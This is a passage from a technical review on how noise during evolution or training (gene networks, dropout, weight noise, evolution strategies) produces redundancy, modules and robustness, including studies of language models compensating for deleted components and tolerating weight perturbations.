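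Error correction alone does not favour modules. Suppose that 12 nodes must store the answers to two ANDs. If six nodes store each answer, changing one answer changes six nodes. If instead four nodes store the first answer, four the second, and four whether the two answers differ, changing one answer changes eight nodes. The closest codewords are then further apart, so the code can correct more errors, but it needs connections between the two computations. The networks evolved for the parallel task split into modules anyway, which fits the idea that extra connections lower fitness. In a sequential task with only three possible answers, the evolved networks used a code spread across the whole network.

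But a penalty on connections can't be the general rule. In *Emergence of robustness against noise*, Peixoto (2011) modelled selection for noise resistance in networks where every node takes the majority value of its inputs and the average number of inputs is fixed. Strong selection produced a small, densely connected core that regulated the remaining nodes. These networks only had to store whether they had started with all nodes at 0 or all at 1, so each additional input gave a node one more vote on which starting state it had been.

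Networks of majority nodes tolerate more noise when each node has more inputs. *The behavior of noise-resilient Boolean networks with diverse topologies* (Peixoto, 2011) gives the noise level above which a large random network of these nodes retains no information about its starting state. The threshold is about 17% of inputs flipped when each node has three inputs, and about 23% when each has five.

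The AND networks also used all eight nodes in their codes, although a single node could have held the answer. Noise therefore seems to penalise connections that bring in irrelevant values and to favour those that bring in redundant copies of a relevant one. If so, noise will produce modules only when the task has parts that can be computed separately, as the parallel task was designed to.

### A noise threshold in gene networks

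Kaneko had found earlier that selection under noise can produce tolerance of mutations, but only if there is enough noise. Kaneko (2008), in *Shaping Robust System through Evolution*, simulated networks of 64 genes whose activity varies continuously, with positive values counting as "on". The activity x_i of gene *i* follows

dx_i/dt = tanh(b·Σ_j J_ij x_j) − x_i + σ·η_i(t).

J_ij is 1 if gene *j* activates gene *i*, −1 if it represses gene *i* and 0 if it has no effect. The constant b sets how sharply genes respond, η_i(t) is random noise and σ is its strength. Every run started with all genes off, and fitness was highest if eight target genes were on once the network had settled. In each generation, Kaneko kept the best quarter of 200 networks, judged by average fitness over 200 runs, and changed one connection in each of their offspring.

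When σ was below about 0.04, the best networks still reached the maximum fitness, but low-fitness mutants remained in the population after many generations. Changing several connections in a top network lowered its average fitness in proportion to the number of changes. Between about 0.04 and 0.12, almost the whole population reached the maximum, and at σ = 0.1, changing a few connections barely lowered fitness. Above 0.12, noise switched target genes off too often for any network to reach the maximum.

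According to Kaneko, a network evolved with little noise needs only one route from its fixed starting state to the target. Noise knocks networks off their route, so at higher σ selection favours those that can reach the target from many different states. These networks can also recover when a mutation diverts the route. Kaneko then ran the evolved networks without noise from random starting states. Networks evolved above the threshold reached the target from a large share of those states, while networks evolved below it did so from only a tiny fraction.

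Amemiya and Sakata (2026), in *A Reexamination of Noise-Driven Robustness Evolution in Gene Regulatory Networks*, rebuilt the 2007 version of this model and released their code. They reproduced its main findings, but the change appeared at a different σ, about 0.1 to 0.2. They suspect that details such as the mutation scheme caused the difference.

They also tested evolved networks from 10,000 random starting states each. Among the networks that sometimes missed the target, the median number of misses fell from 8,080 at σ = 0.005 to 118 at σ = 0.1 and 2 at σ = 0.7, though the decline was not perfectly steady. The evidence that a threshold exists is therefore stronger than the evidence for its exact value, which Kaneko also found to depend on the mutation rate.

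In the models described so far, tolerance of parameter changes is a by-product, as some biologists suspect it is in organisms. Estrella Dzib and Holehouse (2026), in *How is gene-regulatory evolution affected by cell-to-cell variability?*, perturbed the parameters directly. Before each simulated organism developed, they multiplied every regulatory connection by its own random factor with a mean of 1. Multiplying by these non-negative factors could weaken or strengthen a connection but not reverse it or create a new one.

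Under this noise, the evolved connections increasingly had the sign that supports the target pattern, meaning activation between genes that should have the same state and repression between genes that should differ. When many connections push each gene toward its target state, no single connection matters much. The change also shows in the share of feedforward loops that are coherent, meaning that a gene's direct and indirect effects on another gene agree. This share was 50% in unevolved networks, 52% after evolution without noise and 72% after evolution with strong noise.

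On most measures, networks that evolved under more noise also tolerated mutations better. Unlike in Kaneko's model, tolerance increased even without noise. These organisms reproduced sexually, which may be part of the reason, as in the computer studies that Lenski and colleagues describe.

### What the noise requires

McCourt and colleagues showed that codes and modules are typical outcomes, but did not prove that noise makes them necessary. Nearly a fifth of their networks failed to bring the output error below the physical rate.

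A short calculation shows that a low output error requires some redundancy. The output node in an AND network reads at most three nodes, each of which noise has just flipped with probability 0.01. If two inputs with different answers, such as 11 and 01, leave the three nodes differing in only one or two places, a single flip can make some cases ambiguous. The average error is then at least 0.005, whatever the output node's truth table. The median network had a lower error than this, so all three nodes that its output read must nearly always have carried the answer.

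The network thus needs three copies of the answer just before the readout. This requirement leaves open how the network makes the copies and whether the other five nodes are part of the code. Having three copies also gives some tolerance of mutations, because the two intact copies can still determine the output when a mutation corrupts only one.

The result of the calculation depends heavily on the final update being noiseless, which is a standard assumption in the theory of fault-tolerant computing but has no obvious equivalent in a cell. If noise could flip the output node after that update, the output error could not fall below 0.01, however good the code was. As Peixoto notes, von Neumann had already recognised that a noisy circuit with a fixed number of inputs per node cannot make its error arbitrarily small.

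The networks were also tiny. McCourt and colleagues could not evolve networks several orders of magnitude larger because each generation already required simulating up to about 10⁸ networks. For a function of six bits, they started with networks that already worked without noise and evolved them to tolerate it. In the example they show, evolution separated two nodes from the rest and removed many others.

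Nobody seems to have independently replicated these experiments, although the code and data are public. The closest follow-up, *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (Qian, Liang and Fiete, 2025), suggests that the kind of noise matters. Trained neural networks developed modules under noise that grew with a unit's activity, but not under noise of constant size.

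## Dropout and noise in the activity of units

Dropout, the best-known way to make a network's units noisy during training, switches off randomly chosen units at each training step. Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) introduced it in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* to reduce overfitting, in which a network fits accidental features of its training examples and does badly on new ones. Their aim was not to make networks survive damage, but dropout trains networks to give good answers with many of their units missing, which ordinary training does not do.

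### How dropout works

Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, describe the procedure in detail:

1. For each training example, keep each hidden unit with probability q, often 0.5, and set the output of every other hidden unit to zero.
2. Compute the network's answer and the gradient using only the remaining units. The weights of a missing unit get a gradient of zero from that example.
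3. Average the gradients over a small batch of examples, update the weights, and draw new random sets of units for the next batch.
4. After training, use all the units, but multiply their outgoing weights by q so that the next layer receives the same input on average as before.

A network with *n* units has 2ⁿ possible reduced networks, which all share one set of weights. The full network approximates an average of their predictions.

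Both papers argue that dropout stops units from relying on particular other units. Ordinary training adjusts each unit given what all the others are doing, so a unit may end up correcting the mistakes of a few specific units. These corrections can work very well on the training examples and fail on new ones. With dropout, any of the other units may be missing, so a unit has to be useful in many different combinations.

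The papers compare dropout to sexual reproduction, which breaks up sets of genes that work well together. According to a theory they cite, sex therefore favours genes that work with many different other genes, and functions that depend on several small groups of genes instead of one large group. Srivastava and colleagues give the analogy that ten conspiracies of five people each are more likely to succeed than one that needs fifty people to play their parts correctly. The theory fits the computer studies in which sexual populations evolved more tolerance of mutations.

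These comparisons helped motivate dropout, but the evidence for it came from experiments. On a standard test of 10,000 handwritten digits, the best comparable network without dropout had made 160 errors. Hinton and colleagues reduced this to about 130 with dropout and a limit on the size of each unit's incoming weights. Srivastava and colleagues trained two networks of 256 hidden units each, one with dropout and one without, to reproduce images of digits. The two networks did this about equally well. Judging by eye, the researchers found that units in the dropout network seemed to detect strokes, edges and spots, while few units in the other detected anything recognisable.

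### The cost of relying on one unit

Dropout changes the activity of units, not the weights, so it is state noise. But setting a unit's output to zero has the same effect on the rest of the network as setting all its outgoing weights to zero. A network that tolerates dropout therefore also tolerates the deletion of whole units, which is one kind of parameter change. This kind of change differs from noise that alters each weight independently.

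The effect of dropout is easy to calculate for a network with one hidden layer and a linear output. Let h_i be the activity of hidden unit *i*, and W_ki the weight from that unit to output *k*. The rescaling is simplest to do during training, by dividing the activity of each surviving unit by q. Dropout then multiplies h_i by a random number m_i, which is 1/q with probability q and 0 otherwise, so m_i has mean 1 and variance q·(1/q²) − 1 = (1 − q)/q.

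The output is y_k = Σ_i W_ki m_i h_i. Its average is the output without dropout, and because the m_i are independent, their variances add. Dropout therefore raises the average squared error by

((1 − q)/q) · Σ W_ki² h_i²,

where the sum runs over all hidden units and outputs. Srivastava and colleagues derive the same factor for linear regression with randomly missing inputs. They found no exact formula for deep networks.

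At q = 0.5 the factor is 1. Suppose the network must send a signal of size 1 to the output. If one unit carries it, with h = 1 and W = 1, the extra error is 1. If four units carry copies of the signal, each with h = 1 and W = 1/4, the output is still 1 on average, but the extra error is 4 × (1/4)² = 0.25. With *k* copies the extra error is 1/*k*, so dropout favors redundancy. This redundancy also helps after training, because deleting one of the four units lowers the output from 1 to 0.75, while deleting a unit that carries the signal alone lowers it to 0.

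The formula also penalises units that correct each other. If one unit contributes 3 to the output and another contributes −2, the total is 1 but the extra error is 9 + 4 = 13. Two units that contribute 0.5 each give the same total with an extra error of only 0.5.

Dropout favours spreading a signal across several copies of a unit, but weight decay, a common penalty on the sum of all squared weights, does not. For example, one unit with an incoming and an outgoing weight of 1 has a sum of squares of 2. Four units with all their weights at 0.5 together carry the same signal and also have a sum of 2, so weight decay penalises both arrangements equally.

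In a single linear layer, making many copies of each unit protects against dropout as well as any other arrangement, although Srivastava and colleagues thought that copying would be a poor way to survive dropout, just as repeating a message is a poor way to protect it from noise. Suppose that *n* linear hidden units must reproduce *k* independent signals of variance 1 at *k* outputs. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average extra error at q = 0.5 is at least *k*²/*n*. Giving each signal *n*/*k* copies reaches this minimum, but so do arrangements in which every unit carries a mixture of all the signals.

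Dropout therefore favours redundancy but does not determine what form it takes. More efficient codes need a nonlinear decoding step, such as the majority vote in the Boolean networks. The later layers of a deep network could provide such a step.

### Which kinds of noise produce modules

The Boolean networks evolved under noise also divided into modules. Qian and colleagues tested whether noise has this effect on neural networks trained by gradient descent. Their networks had four inputs, three fully connected hidden layers of 32 units each, and four outputs. Each output had to be a different nonlinear function of one input. The units were leaky ReLUs, which pass on positive values unchanged and multiply negative ones by 0.1.

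In one study, random noise with a mean of zero and a variance of σ²|h|^α, where σ = 0.1, was added to the activity h of each hidden unit during training. When α = 0, the noise is additive, and its variance is the same at every activity level. When α = 1, the variance is proportional to the magnitude of the activity, as in a Poisson process and in some real neurons. When α = 2, the noise is multiplicative, and its standard deviation is 10% of the magnitude of the activity.

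To count modules, they grouped the units of each layer by the similarity of their incoming weights. They then computed the eigenvalues of the graph Laplacian, a matrix that has one eigenvalue near zero for each group that is nearly separate from the others.

| Network | Noise | Penalty that the noise adds | Modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear | Additive | σ²ΣW² | None |
| Nonlinear | Poisson | σ²ΣW²\|h\| | Four |
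| Nonlinear | Multiplicative | σ²ΣW²h² | Four |
| Linear | Multiplicative | σ²ΣW²h² | None |

The penalties come from the same calculation as for dropout and are exact for one hidden layer with a linear output. The penalty for additive noise does not contain h, so this noise acts like weight decay.

Rotational symmetry explains why training may not favor keeping a network's signals in separate units. Suppose two linear hidden units carry signals *a* and *b* to two outputs. Each unit can carry one signal, with an outgoing weight of 1. The units can instead carry the mixtures (*a* + *b*)/√2 and (*b* − *a*)/√2, which rotates the pair of activities by 45 degrees, and the output weights can reverse the rotation. Each of the four output weights is then 1/√2 or −1/√2, with a square of 1/2.

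Under additive noise, the penalty is 2σ² for both arrangements. Under multiplicative noise, it is σ²(*a*² + *b*²) for both, because rotation does not change the sum of the squared activities. Neither kind of noise therefore favors separate signals, and since only a few of the infinitely many rotations keep the signals apart, training almost always ends with a mixture.

Poisson noise can break the symmetry even in a linear network. If *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, the penalty is σ² for separate signals and 1.41σ² for the mixture. Qian and colleagues trained a linear network with Poisson noise on examples that each had only one nonzero input, and the network developed modules.

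Nonlinear units break the symmetry more generally, because mixing signals before a leaky ReLU gives a different result from mixing them after it. A network that mixes its inputs early must produce terms that depend on the wrong inputs and cancel them later. If noise grows with activity, the noise in these terms does not cancel, so mixing raises the error. Qian and colleagues argue that additive noise leaves the symmetry intact in nonlinear networks too. Their argument is weaker for these networks than for linear ones, because rotating the weights of a nonlinear network changes what it computes. The result therefore depends more on the simulations.

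Unlike the main experiment, the linear control also had no bias terms (constants added to each unit's input) and only had to copy its four inputs. The rotation argument makes the result less surprising, but because of these differences, the control does not by itself isolate the effect of nonlinearity.

Dropout noise is multiplicative. When dropout removes a unit with activity h, the disturbance is −h, so its typical size is proportional to the unit's activity. Qian and colleagues trained a network with a 5% probability of dropping each unit, and it also became modular.

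They also replaced the noise with a fixed penalty equal to the sum of W²h² over all layers. The penalty produced modules in networks of leaky ReLUs, but weaker ones in networks whose units level off at high input. When the task required combining two of the four signals in either the first or the last layer, the trained networks combined them in that layer and kept them separate elsewhere.

Stronger noise produced clearer modules but made the network less accurate, even when Qian and colleagues measured its error with the noise turned off. They chose σ = 0.1 because it roughly balanced clear modules against accuracy.

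The number of distinct training examples needed to produce the modules also grew exponentially with the number of inputs. To learn that an output doesn't depend on a certain input, a network needs examples that are close together and differ in that input. If it takes ten examples to cover the range of one input, it takes about 10,000 to cover four. Networks trained with the penalty handled noise better than networks trained with weight decay, but only when they had enough data to become modular. Multiplicative noise is therefore unlikely to reveal the modules of a task with dozens of independent parts, unless something else narrows the search.

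### Dropout in language models

Most developers of large language models seem to have stopped using dropout, so it no longer puts pressure on their networks. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) trace the decline in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*. Hinton and colleagues dropped half of the hidden units. BERT, GPT-2 and T5, language models from 2018 to 2020, used a rate of 10%, and the developers of the LLaMA models did not report any dropout.

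The main reason is that pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, often makes only one pass, or epoch, through the data. A model that sees each passage once has little chance to overfit it. *One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) suggested using no dropout in the first epoch and raising the rate in later ones if data were scarce.

Liu and colleagues tested this by pretraining BERT and two Pythia models, with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters. They compared no dropout with rates of 10% and 30%, and with dropout during only the first 35% of training. Performance worsened as the dropout rate increased. The models without dropout predicted text better, did better on tests of grammar and question answering, and were slightly better at judging whether one sentence follows from another.

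More recent evidence mostly supports the view that dropout is now uncommon. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues report in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) that many recent language models omit it. They tested eight models with between 8 and 36 billion parameters, and none was trained with dropout, according to the models' technical documents.

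Microsoft AI (2026) pretrained its model MAI-Base-1 with 15% dropout on the output of every layer. The company described such high dropout as non-standard, but reported that it improved results in smaller trial runs and complemented weight decay.

Repeated data may explain why Microsoft AI and Liu and colleagues reached different conclusions. Microsoft AI's model was pretrained on 30 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). This amounted to 1.03 epochs overall, but the model was trained on its mathematics data 5.3 times on average, its code 2.2 times, and only about half of its web text. It could have overfitted the repeated material. However, the two studies also differed in model size and in where they applied dropout, and Microsoft AI did not report separate results for repeated and unrepeated data.

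Liu and colleagues also tested whether dropout affects how BERT stores facts, by trying to change individual facts with two editing methods. One method worked better on models pretrained without dropout than on models pretrained with it, and the other worked equally well on both. They suggest that dropout makes a model store several independent copies of each fact, so an edit may miss some. The squared-error formula predicts the same, but the evidence is indirect because they did not look for the copies.

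### Compensation for deleted components

Fornasiere and colleagues found that language models trained without dropout can still tolerate a good deal of it, which suggests that their redundancy has another source. They showed each model two sentences, applied dropout to its activity on one of them, and asked which sentence was about a certain topic. Accuracy stayed at 95% or more up to a dropout rate of between 46% and 86%, depending on the model. The questions were very easy, though, and a model could sometimes answer by elimination from the undisturbed sentence.

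Deleting parts of a model gives more detailed evidence. Most language models are transformers, which alternate two kinds of layer. Attention layers, which consist of units called heads, move information between positions in the text. MLP layers process the information at each position. Every layer adds its output to a running total, which the model uses to score each possible next token. Earlier researchers had found "backup" heads in GPT-2 Small that contributed more after the heads that normally did a task were deleted. They suggested that dropout in training caused this.

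In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same kind of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 prompts that tested factual knowledge and replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts. When they did this to an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the right answer. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, these changes together made up for about 70% of the lost score.

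This shows that dropout is not necessary for compensation, though dropout could still strengthen it. McGrath and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that gradient descent may occasionally break parts of a network during training, creating a "natural dropout" that favors backup components.

Some of the compensation may be a side effect of the model's arithmetic rather than the work of backup components. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, deleted individual heads in several families of models and found that compensation was widespread but incomplete, and varied greatly from one token to the next. One cause was normalisation, which rescales the running total before the model computes its scores. Deleting a head usually makes the total smaller, so the rescaling amplifies everything that remains. By a rough estimate, this made up for 30% of a deleted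 head's direct contribution.

They traced another part of the compensation to neurons that partly cancel earlier contributions. Suppose a head adds 1 to the right answer's score and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response. Deleting the head removes both effects, so the score falls by 0.3. A researcher who expected a fall of 1 would record 0.7 of repair, even though the pair's entire contribution of 0.3 has been lost. The later neuron also doesn't protect against smaller changes, since halving the head's output halves the pair's contribution.

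*Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the compensation in one GPT-2 Small task to two heads that cancel in this way. It found that the backup heads worked differently.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that compensation generally comes from opposition already present in the intact model. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the signal separating the two answers. The researchers weakened this signal in steps, removed it and then reversed it, and measured how later components responded.

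The responses were close to straight lines, whereas a backup that switched on only after a loss would do nothing at first and then respond suddenly. Of 81 later components, 52 opposed the main signal in proportion to its strength and 16 reinforced it. Ahmad and colleagues had selected these components for their connection to words for truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold for others.

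But a straight-line response doesn't rule out real redundancy. If one component contributes *s* and a later one contributes 1 − *s*, the total is always 1, even though the later component responds in exact proportion to changes in the first. The later component counts as a substitute if it ends up supporting the right answer, but not if it merely stops opposing it. In the experiments by McGrath and colleagues, some later attention layers began to contribute more support. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) also reports that components with little influence in the intact model became important once the main circuit was gone. Some of the compensation therefore seems to come from working substitutes.

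Rushing and Nanda suggest how substitutes could arise without any pressure to survive deletion. In their "iterative inference" hypothesis, the running total is a draft answer, and many layers each reduce its remaining error. If each of ten layers removed half of the remaining error, about 0.1% would be left at the end. With any one of those layers deleted, about 0.2% would be left. Tolerance of deletion would then be a by-product of solving a problem in small steps. As evidence, they report that the backup heads in GPT-2 Small sometimes do the same task as the main heads in ordinary text. But they note that some heads that perform basic tasks, such as continuing a repeated pattern, don't seem to have substitutes, so the hypothesis cannot cover the whole model.

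None of the deletion studies compared otherwise identical models trained with and without dropout, so it is still unknown how much redundancy dropout adds in a language model. Liu and colleagues trained suitable pairs of models, and deleting components from them would test this directly.

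## Noise added to the weights

Weight noise, which adds a random number to every weight, is the closest counterpart of mutation in neural network training. Like a mutation, it changes how parts work, whereas dropout briefly silences whole units. Researchers began using weight noise in the 1990s, partly to make networks tolerate faulty hardware. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to a 1996 paper by An, who studied whether noise during training helps networks perform better on new examples.

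At each step, the method draws a random change ε, computes the gradient of the loss at θ + ε, discards ε, and uses the gradient to update the original weights θ. Over many steps, training minimises the average loss over randomly perturbed copies of the network. For noise of variance s², that average is roughly L(θ) + (s²/2) tr H, where H is the Hessian of the loss, so training penalises curvature as well as errors.

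Unlike a mutation, the noise does not carry over to the next step. But the pressure toward robustness is far stronger than in most organisms, because the noise changes every weight at every step.

### Balanced layers and parallel paths

Take a network with a single hidden unit, y = w·u·x, whose weights satisfy w·u = 1. Add independent noise to each weight, a to w and b to u, both with variance s². The output becomes

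(w + a)(u + b)·x = (1 + w·b + u·a + a·b)·x.

The three random terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add:

variance of y = (s²(w² + u²) + s⁴)·x².

Because w·u = 1, w² + u² equals (w − u)² + 2, which is smallest when w and u are both 1 or both −1. For those weights, with s = 0.1 and x = 1, the variance is 0.0201. With w = 10 and u = 0.1 it is 1.0002, so the typical error is as large as the output.

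Both networks compute the same function through the same two connections. The noise therefore determines only how the scaling of the signal is divided between the layers, not the design of the circuit. Weight decay would select the same balance without noise, since s²(w² + u²) is a penalty on squared weights.

Adding parallel paths allows different designs, and noise can favor one over another. Suppose k hidden units each carry a share 1/k of the signal, with both weights equal to 1/√k. The variance for x = 1 is 2s² + k·s⁴, so extra paths slightly increase the error. Each path carries less of the signal, but its weights are also smaller, and noise of constant size disturbs small weights proportionally more.

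The result reverses if the noise on each weight is proportional to the weight's size. The variance is then (2s² + s⁴)/k, which falls as paths are added, but it no longer depends on how the layers are balanced. With s = 0.1:

| Network | Variance, constant noise | Variance, proportional noise |
|---|---|---|
| One path, w = u = 1 | 0.0201 | 0.0201 |
| One path, w = 10 and u = 0.1 | 1.0002 | 0.0201 |
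| 100 paths, all weights 0.1 | 0.0300 | 0.0002 |

Proportional noise thus favours redundancy, as dropout does. This fits the gene-network simulations by Estrella Dzib and Holehouse, which used such noise. A mutation that slows an enzyme by some percentage resembles proportional noise, while one that creates a new regulatory link is more like constant noise, which can make a zero weight nonzero.

### Evolution strategies and mutation

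Evolution strategies are training methods that also optimise average performance over a cloud of perturbed weights, but without computing gradients. At each step, the algorithm draws N random changes ε_i, measures the performance F of each perturbed network, and moves the weights in the direction of

(1/N) Σ F(θ + ε_i)·ε_i.

Changes that led to good performance get more weight in this sum. On average, the sum points in the direction that raises the cloud's average performance fastest.

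A tall, narrow peak can therefore have a lower average under noise than a shorter, broader one. For bell-shaped peaks in the performance of a network with one weight, averaging over noise of standard deviation s multiplies the height of a peak of width τ by τ/√(τ² + s²). At s = 0.01, a peak of height 1.2 and width 0.1 averages 1.19, while a peak of height 1 and width 1 averages 1.00. At s = 0.1, the narrow peak averages only 0.85, while the broad one still averages 1.00. The order changes at about s = 0.067, much as tolerant genotypes overtake fast ones above a certain mutation rate.

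Not every evolutionary algorithm has this property. In *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023) analysed a simpler class that tries random changes one at a time and keeps the best. They proved that as the number of trials grows and the changes shrink, the selected change converges in mean to a step of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is gradient descent on small random batches of examples. On a small enough scale the loss surface is nearly a plane, so the best change of a given length points straight downhill.

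A plane has no curvature, however, so selection in this limit does not reward tolerance of further changes. The biological model behind the proof also assumes that new mutations are rare in the population as a whole, and van Nimwegen and colleagues found that populations do not gather at tolerant genotypes under that condition. The theorem therefore links evolution to training under conditions where neither is expected to favour robustness. It excludes evolution strategies because they combine the results of several trials.

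Kucharavy and colleagues also trained a 9,854-parameter network to read handwritten digits by trying about 20 random changes per step. It exceeded 60% accuracy after 800 steps. About half of random changes improved an untrained network, but all of them were harmful at the optimum.

They suggest that networks with flat minima recognise the same pattern through several redundant features. In their tests, the network with the flattest minimum performed best on corrupted images but was no better at learning digits left out of its training. This is weak evidence for the role of flatness, because they trained that network with dropout on both its units and its input images, which directly rewards tolerance of missing pixels.

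### Training for large perturbations

Jacobson and colleagues wanted networks that tolerate changes to their weights, for use on analogue chips. These chips can run neural networks on less energy than digital ones, but they store each weight as an electrical conductance, which drifts and varies from one device to the next. Most of their experiments used ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. They scaled the noise to the largest weight in each filter (a group of weights that the network applies together), so that rescaling the network's layers would not reduce the noise's effect.

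They compared random noise with sharpness-aware minimisation, which computes each gradient after shifting the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss fastest. For both methods, they tried a constant perturbation and one that ramped up from zero. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly at four levels of test noise, using the best training strength for each level. The ramped results use a quadratic schedule. Without test noise, the ordinary network scored 79.3%.

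| Training | Test noise 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.2 | 72.0 | 56.2 | 47.1 |
| Random noise, constant | 77.7 | 76.3 | 71.0 | 61.4 |
| Random noise, ramped | 78.3 | 77.0 | 72.4 | 65.3 |
| Worst-case, constant | 79.1 | 76.8 | 66.5 | 53.6 |
| Worst-case, ramped | 79.5 | 77.1 | 68.1 | 60.2 |

Worst-case training did best against small noise, while training with random noise did best against large noise. Jacobson and colleagues attribute this change to an optimisation problem in which a strong worst-case perturbation quickly drives the network into a flat region with tiny gradients, and training stalls before it finds a low loss. At the largest worst-case perturbation they tried, accuracy under test noise of 0.07 was only 19%. Ramping up the perturbation during training helps because the early steps, when the learning rate is highest, take place with little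 perturbation.

Training with more noise than the network would meet in use usually helped as well. With test noise of 0.07, accuracy was 61.4% after training at 0.08 and 59.4% after training at 0.07. The advantage was negligible at the lowest noise level. The paper also derives an upper bound on the loss on new examples, which is the sum of the noisy training loss and a penalty that shrinks as the training noise grows. Training with slightly more noise than the network will meet can therefore reduce this bound. However, training at 0.08 lowered accuracy in noise-free tests from 79.3% to 77.1%.

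In simulations of real memory devices, perturbing the weights during training also helped more when the device's errors were larger. On a device with large errors, accuracy was 65.6% with ordinary training and 74.3% with ramped random noise. On a device with errors about a tenth as large, worst-case training with ramping was best, at 80.8%, but ordinary training reached 79.3%.

Training can thus produce tolerance of weight changes when that tolerance improves performance during training. How the networks changed internally is less clear, because the study measured only their accuracy. Its noise scales with a filter's largest weight, so the networks could have reduced the damage by spreading a signal over many connections of similar size, as with proportional noise. Comparing the weights of the ordinary and noise-trained networks would show whether the noise-trained ones did this.

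Jacobson and colleagues also tracked an ordinary network's accuracy during training. Accuracy without noise kept rising, but accuracy with noise added to the weights peaked early and then declined.

### Noise tolerance in language models

Language models can tolerate random weight changes without having trained on them. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, moved the weights of several models in random directions and tested the changed models on benchmarks. With noise of standard deviation 0.001 on each weight, Qwen2.5-7B kept its scores on general knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety. At 0.003 its coding score fell from 0.88 to 0.80, and at 0.006 it was zero.

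The region in which scores hold steady when noise is added to the weights is called a basin. In one model family, the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, had no clear basin, while the 32-billion-parameter model's basin was nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion-parameter model's.

The floor of the basin is flat partly because of how performance is measured. An answer counts as correct as long as the model still produces it, however much its confidence has dropped. When Chen and colleagues used a benchmark based on the model's probabilities, the scores changed smoothly. They argue that all-or-nothing scoring explains only part of the flatness, since the wording of answers often changed inside the basin while the final answer stayed correct.

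Models also seem to tolerate less noise in their weights after long training. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, pretrained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on between 4 and 128 billion tokens of web text. They lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of every run to make runs of different lengths comparable. They then added Gaussian noise of fixed size to the finished weights and measured the rise in perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token.

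The rise in perplexity caused by the noise grew steadily with the length of training, even though longer training lowered the perplexity of the undamaged model. If noise had always added the same amount to the loss, the rise would have shrunk as training went on. When the noise was large enough, the damaged model's perplexity first fell with more training and then rose again, and larger noise made it start rising earlier.

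Springer and colleagues explain the trend with a larger version of the two-weight example. A two-layer linear network has to reproduce a d × d matrix, and learns its components one at a time, strongest first. Suppose that the layers are balanced. Learning a component of strength c then removes an error of c², but the noise on the weights that carry it adds 2d·s²·c. The net change in the noisy loss is

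(2d·s² − c)·c.

With d = 100 and s = 0.05, 2d·s² is 0.5. Learning a component of strength 2 lowers the noisy loss by 3, while learning one of strength 0.3 raises it by 0.06. On this account, late training makes a model more sensitive because it adds weak components that noise easily spoils, and the model's earlier knowledge need not have become more fragile.

Chen and colleagues report the opposite trend, with the basin widening throughout the pretraining of a 127-million-parameter model. Both results may be right, because the training lengths hardly overlap. Chen and colleagues describe their run as eight times the standard compute-optimal length, which is about 160 tokens per parameter. The 30-million-parameter model behind Springer and colleagues' main results was trained on between 130 and 4,300 tokens per parameter. Tolerance could increase early in training and decrease later, as it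 did in the image network. But Springer and colleagues' comparison is better controlled, because each of their models reached the end of its own learning-rate schedule.

Chen and colleagues trained two versions of the same 127-million-parameter language model, one with ordinary methods and one with noise of standard deviation 0.01 added to every weight. After 300,000 steps, the noise-trained model had a considerably wider basin, and its loss on held-out text was only slightly higher, at 2.97 compared with 2.94. Fine-tuning on instructions also did less damage to the noise-trained model, raising its loss on the original kind of text by 0.40, compared with 0.55 for the ordinary model.

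Springer and colleagues found a related problem with fine-tuning in a larger model. A version of OLMo-1B pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse after instruction training than one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. They found no such loss in OLMo-7B when it was pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

### Sensitivity of the training path

A much smaller change can have a large effect if training continues after it. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, copied a 76.8-million-parameter language model partway through pretraining and changed the weights of one copy by a nominal 10⁻⁵. Both copies then trained for 200 more steps on identical batches. By the end, their losses were almost the same, but their most likely next tokens differed in 35.7% of cases and their benchmark answers differed in 16.2%.

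The two copies were nearly identical just after the change of 10⁻⁵ and separated as training continued. Each gradient depends on the current weights, so a difference in weights leads to a different update, which adds to the difference. If the gap grew by 5% per step, 200 steps would multiply it by about 17,000 and turn 10⁻⁵ into 0.17. A finished model takes no further steps to amplify the change, so the result does not imply that a change of 10⁻⁵ would alter a third of its predictions.

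The result also came from an unusually sensitive moment, step 2,000 of 5,000. For copies made at step 4,000, disagreement was only 1–1.5% even after 1,000 further steps, compared with about 27% for copies made at step 2,000. In OLMo-1B, disagreement was about 2.3%. Much of the variation follows the learning rate, since a difference can grow more when steps are larger. Across ten checkpoints, the correlation between the learning rate and the final gap between updates was 0.98.

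Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, found an even more sensitive period at the start of training. Changing one weight of an untrained image network was enough to make it reach a different solution. The same change had much less effect after only 0.5% of training, and halfway through, only very large changes had any effect. The training path therefore became more stable over time, whereas Springer and colleagues found that longer training made finished models less tolerant of changes to their weights.

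Whether the function survived in these experiments depends on how the function is defined. The copies of the language model predicted text about equally well, so it survived by the measure that training optimises. But the copies' answers were not consistent enough for a user who needed the same answers from both.

### Basins and single critical weights

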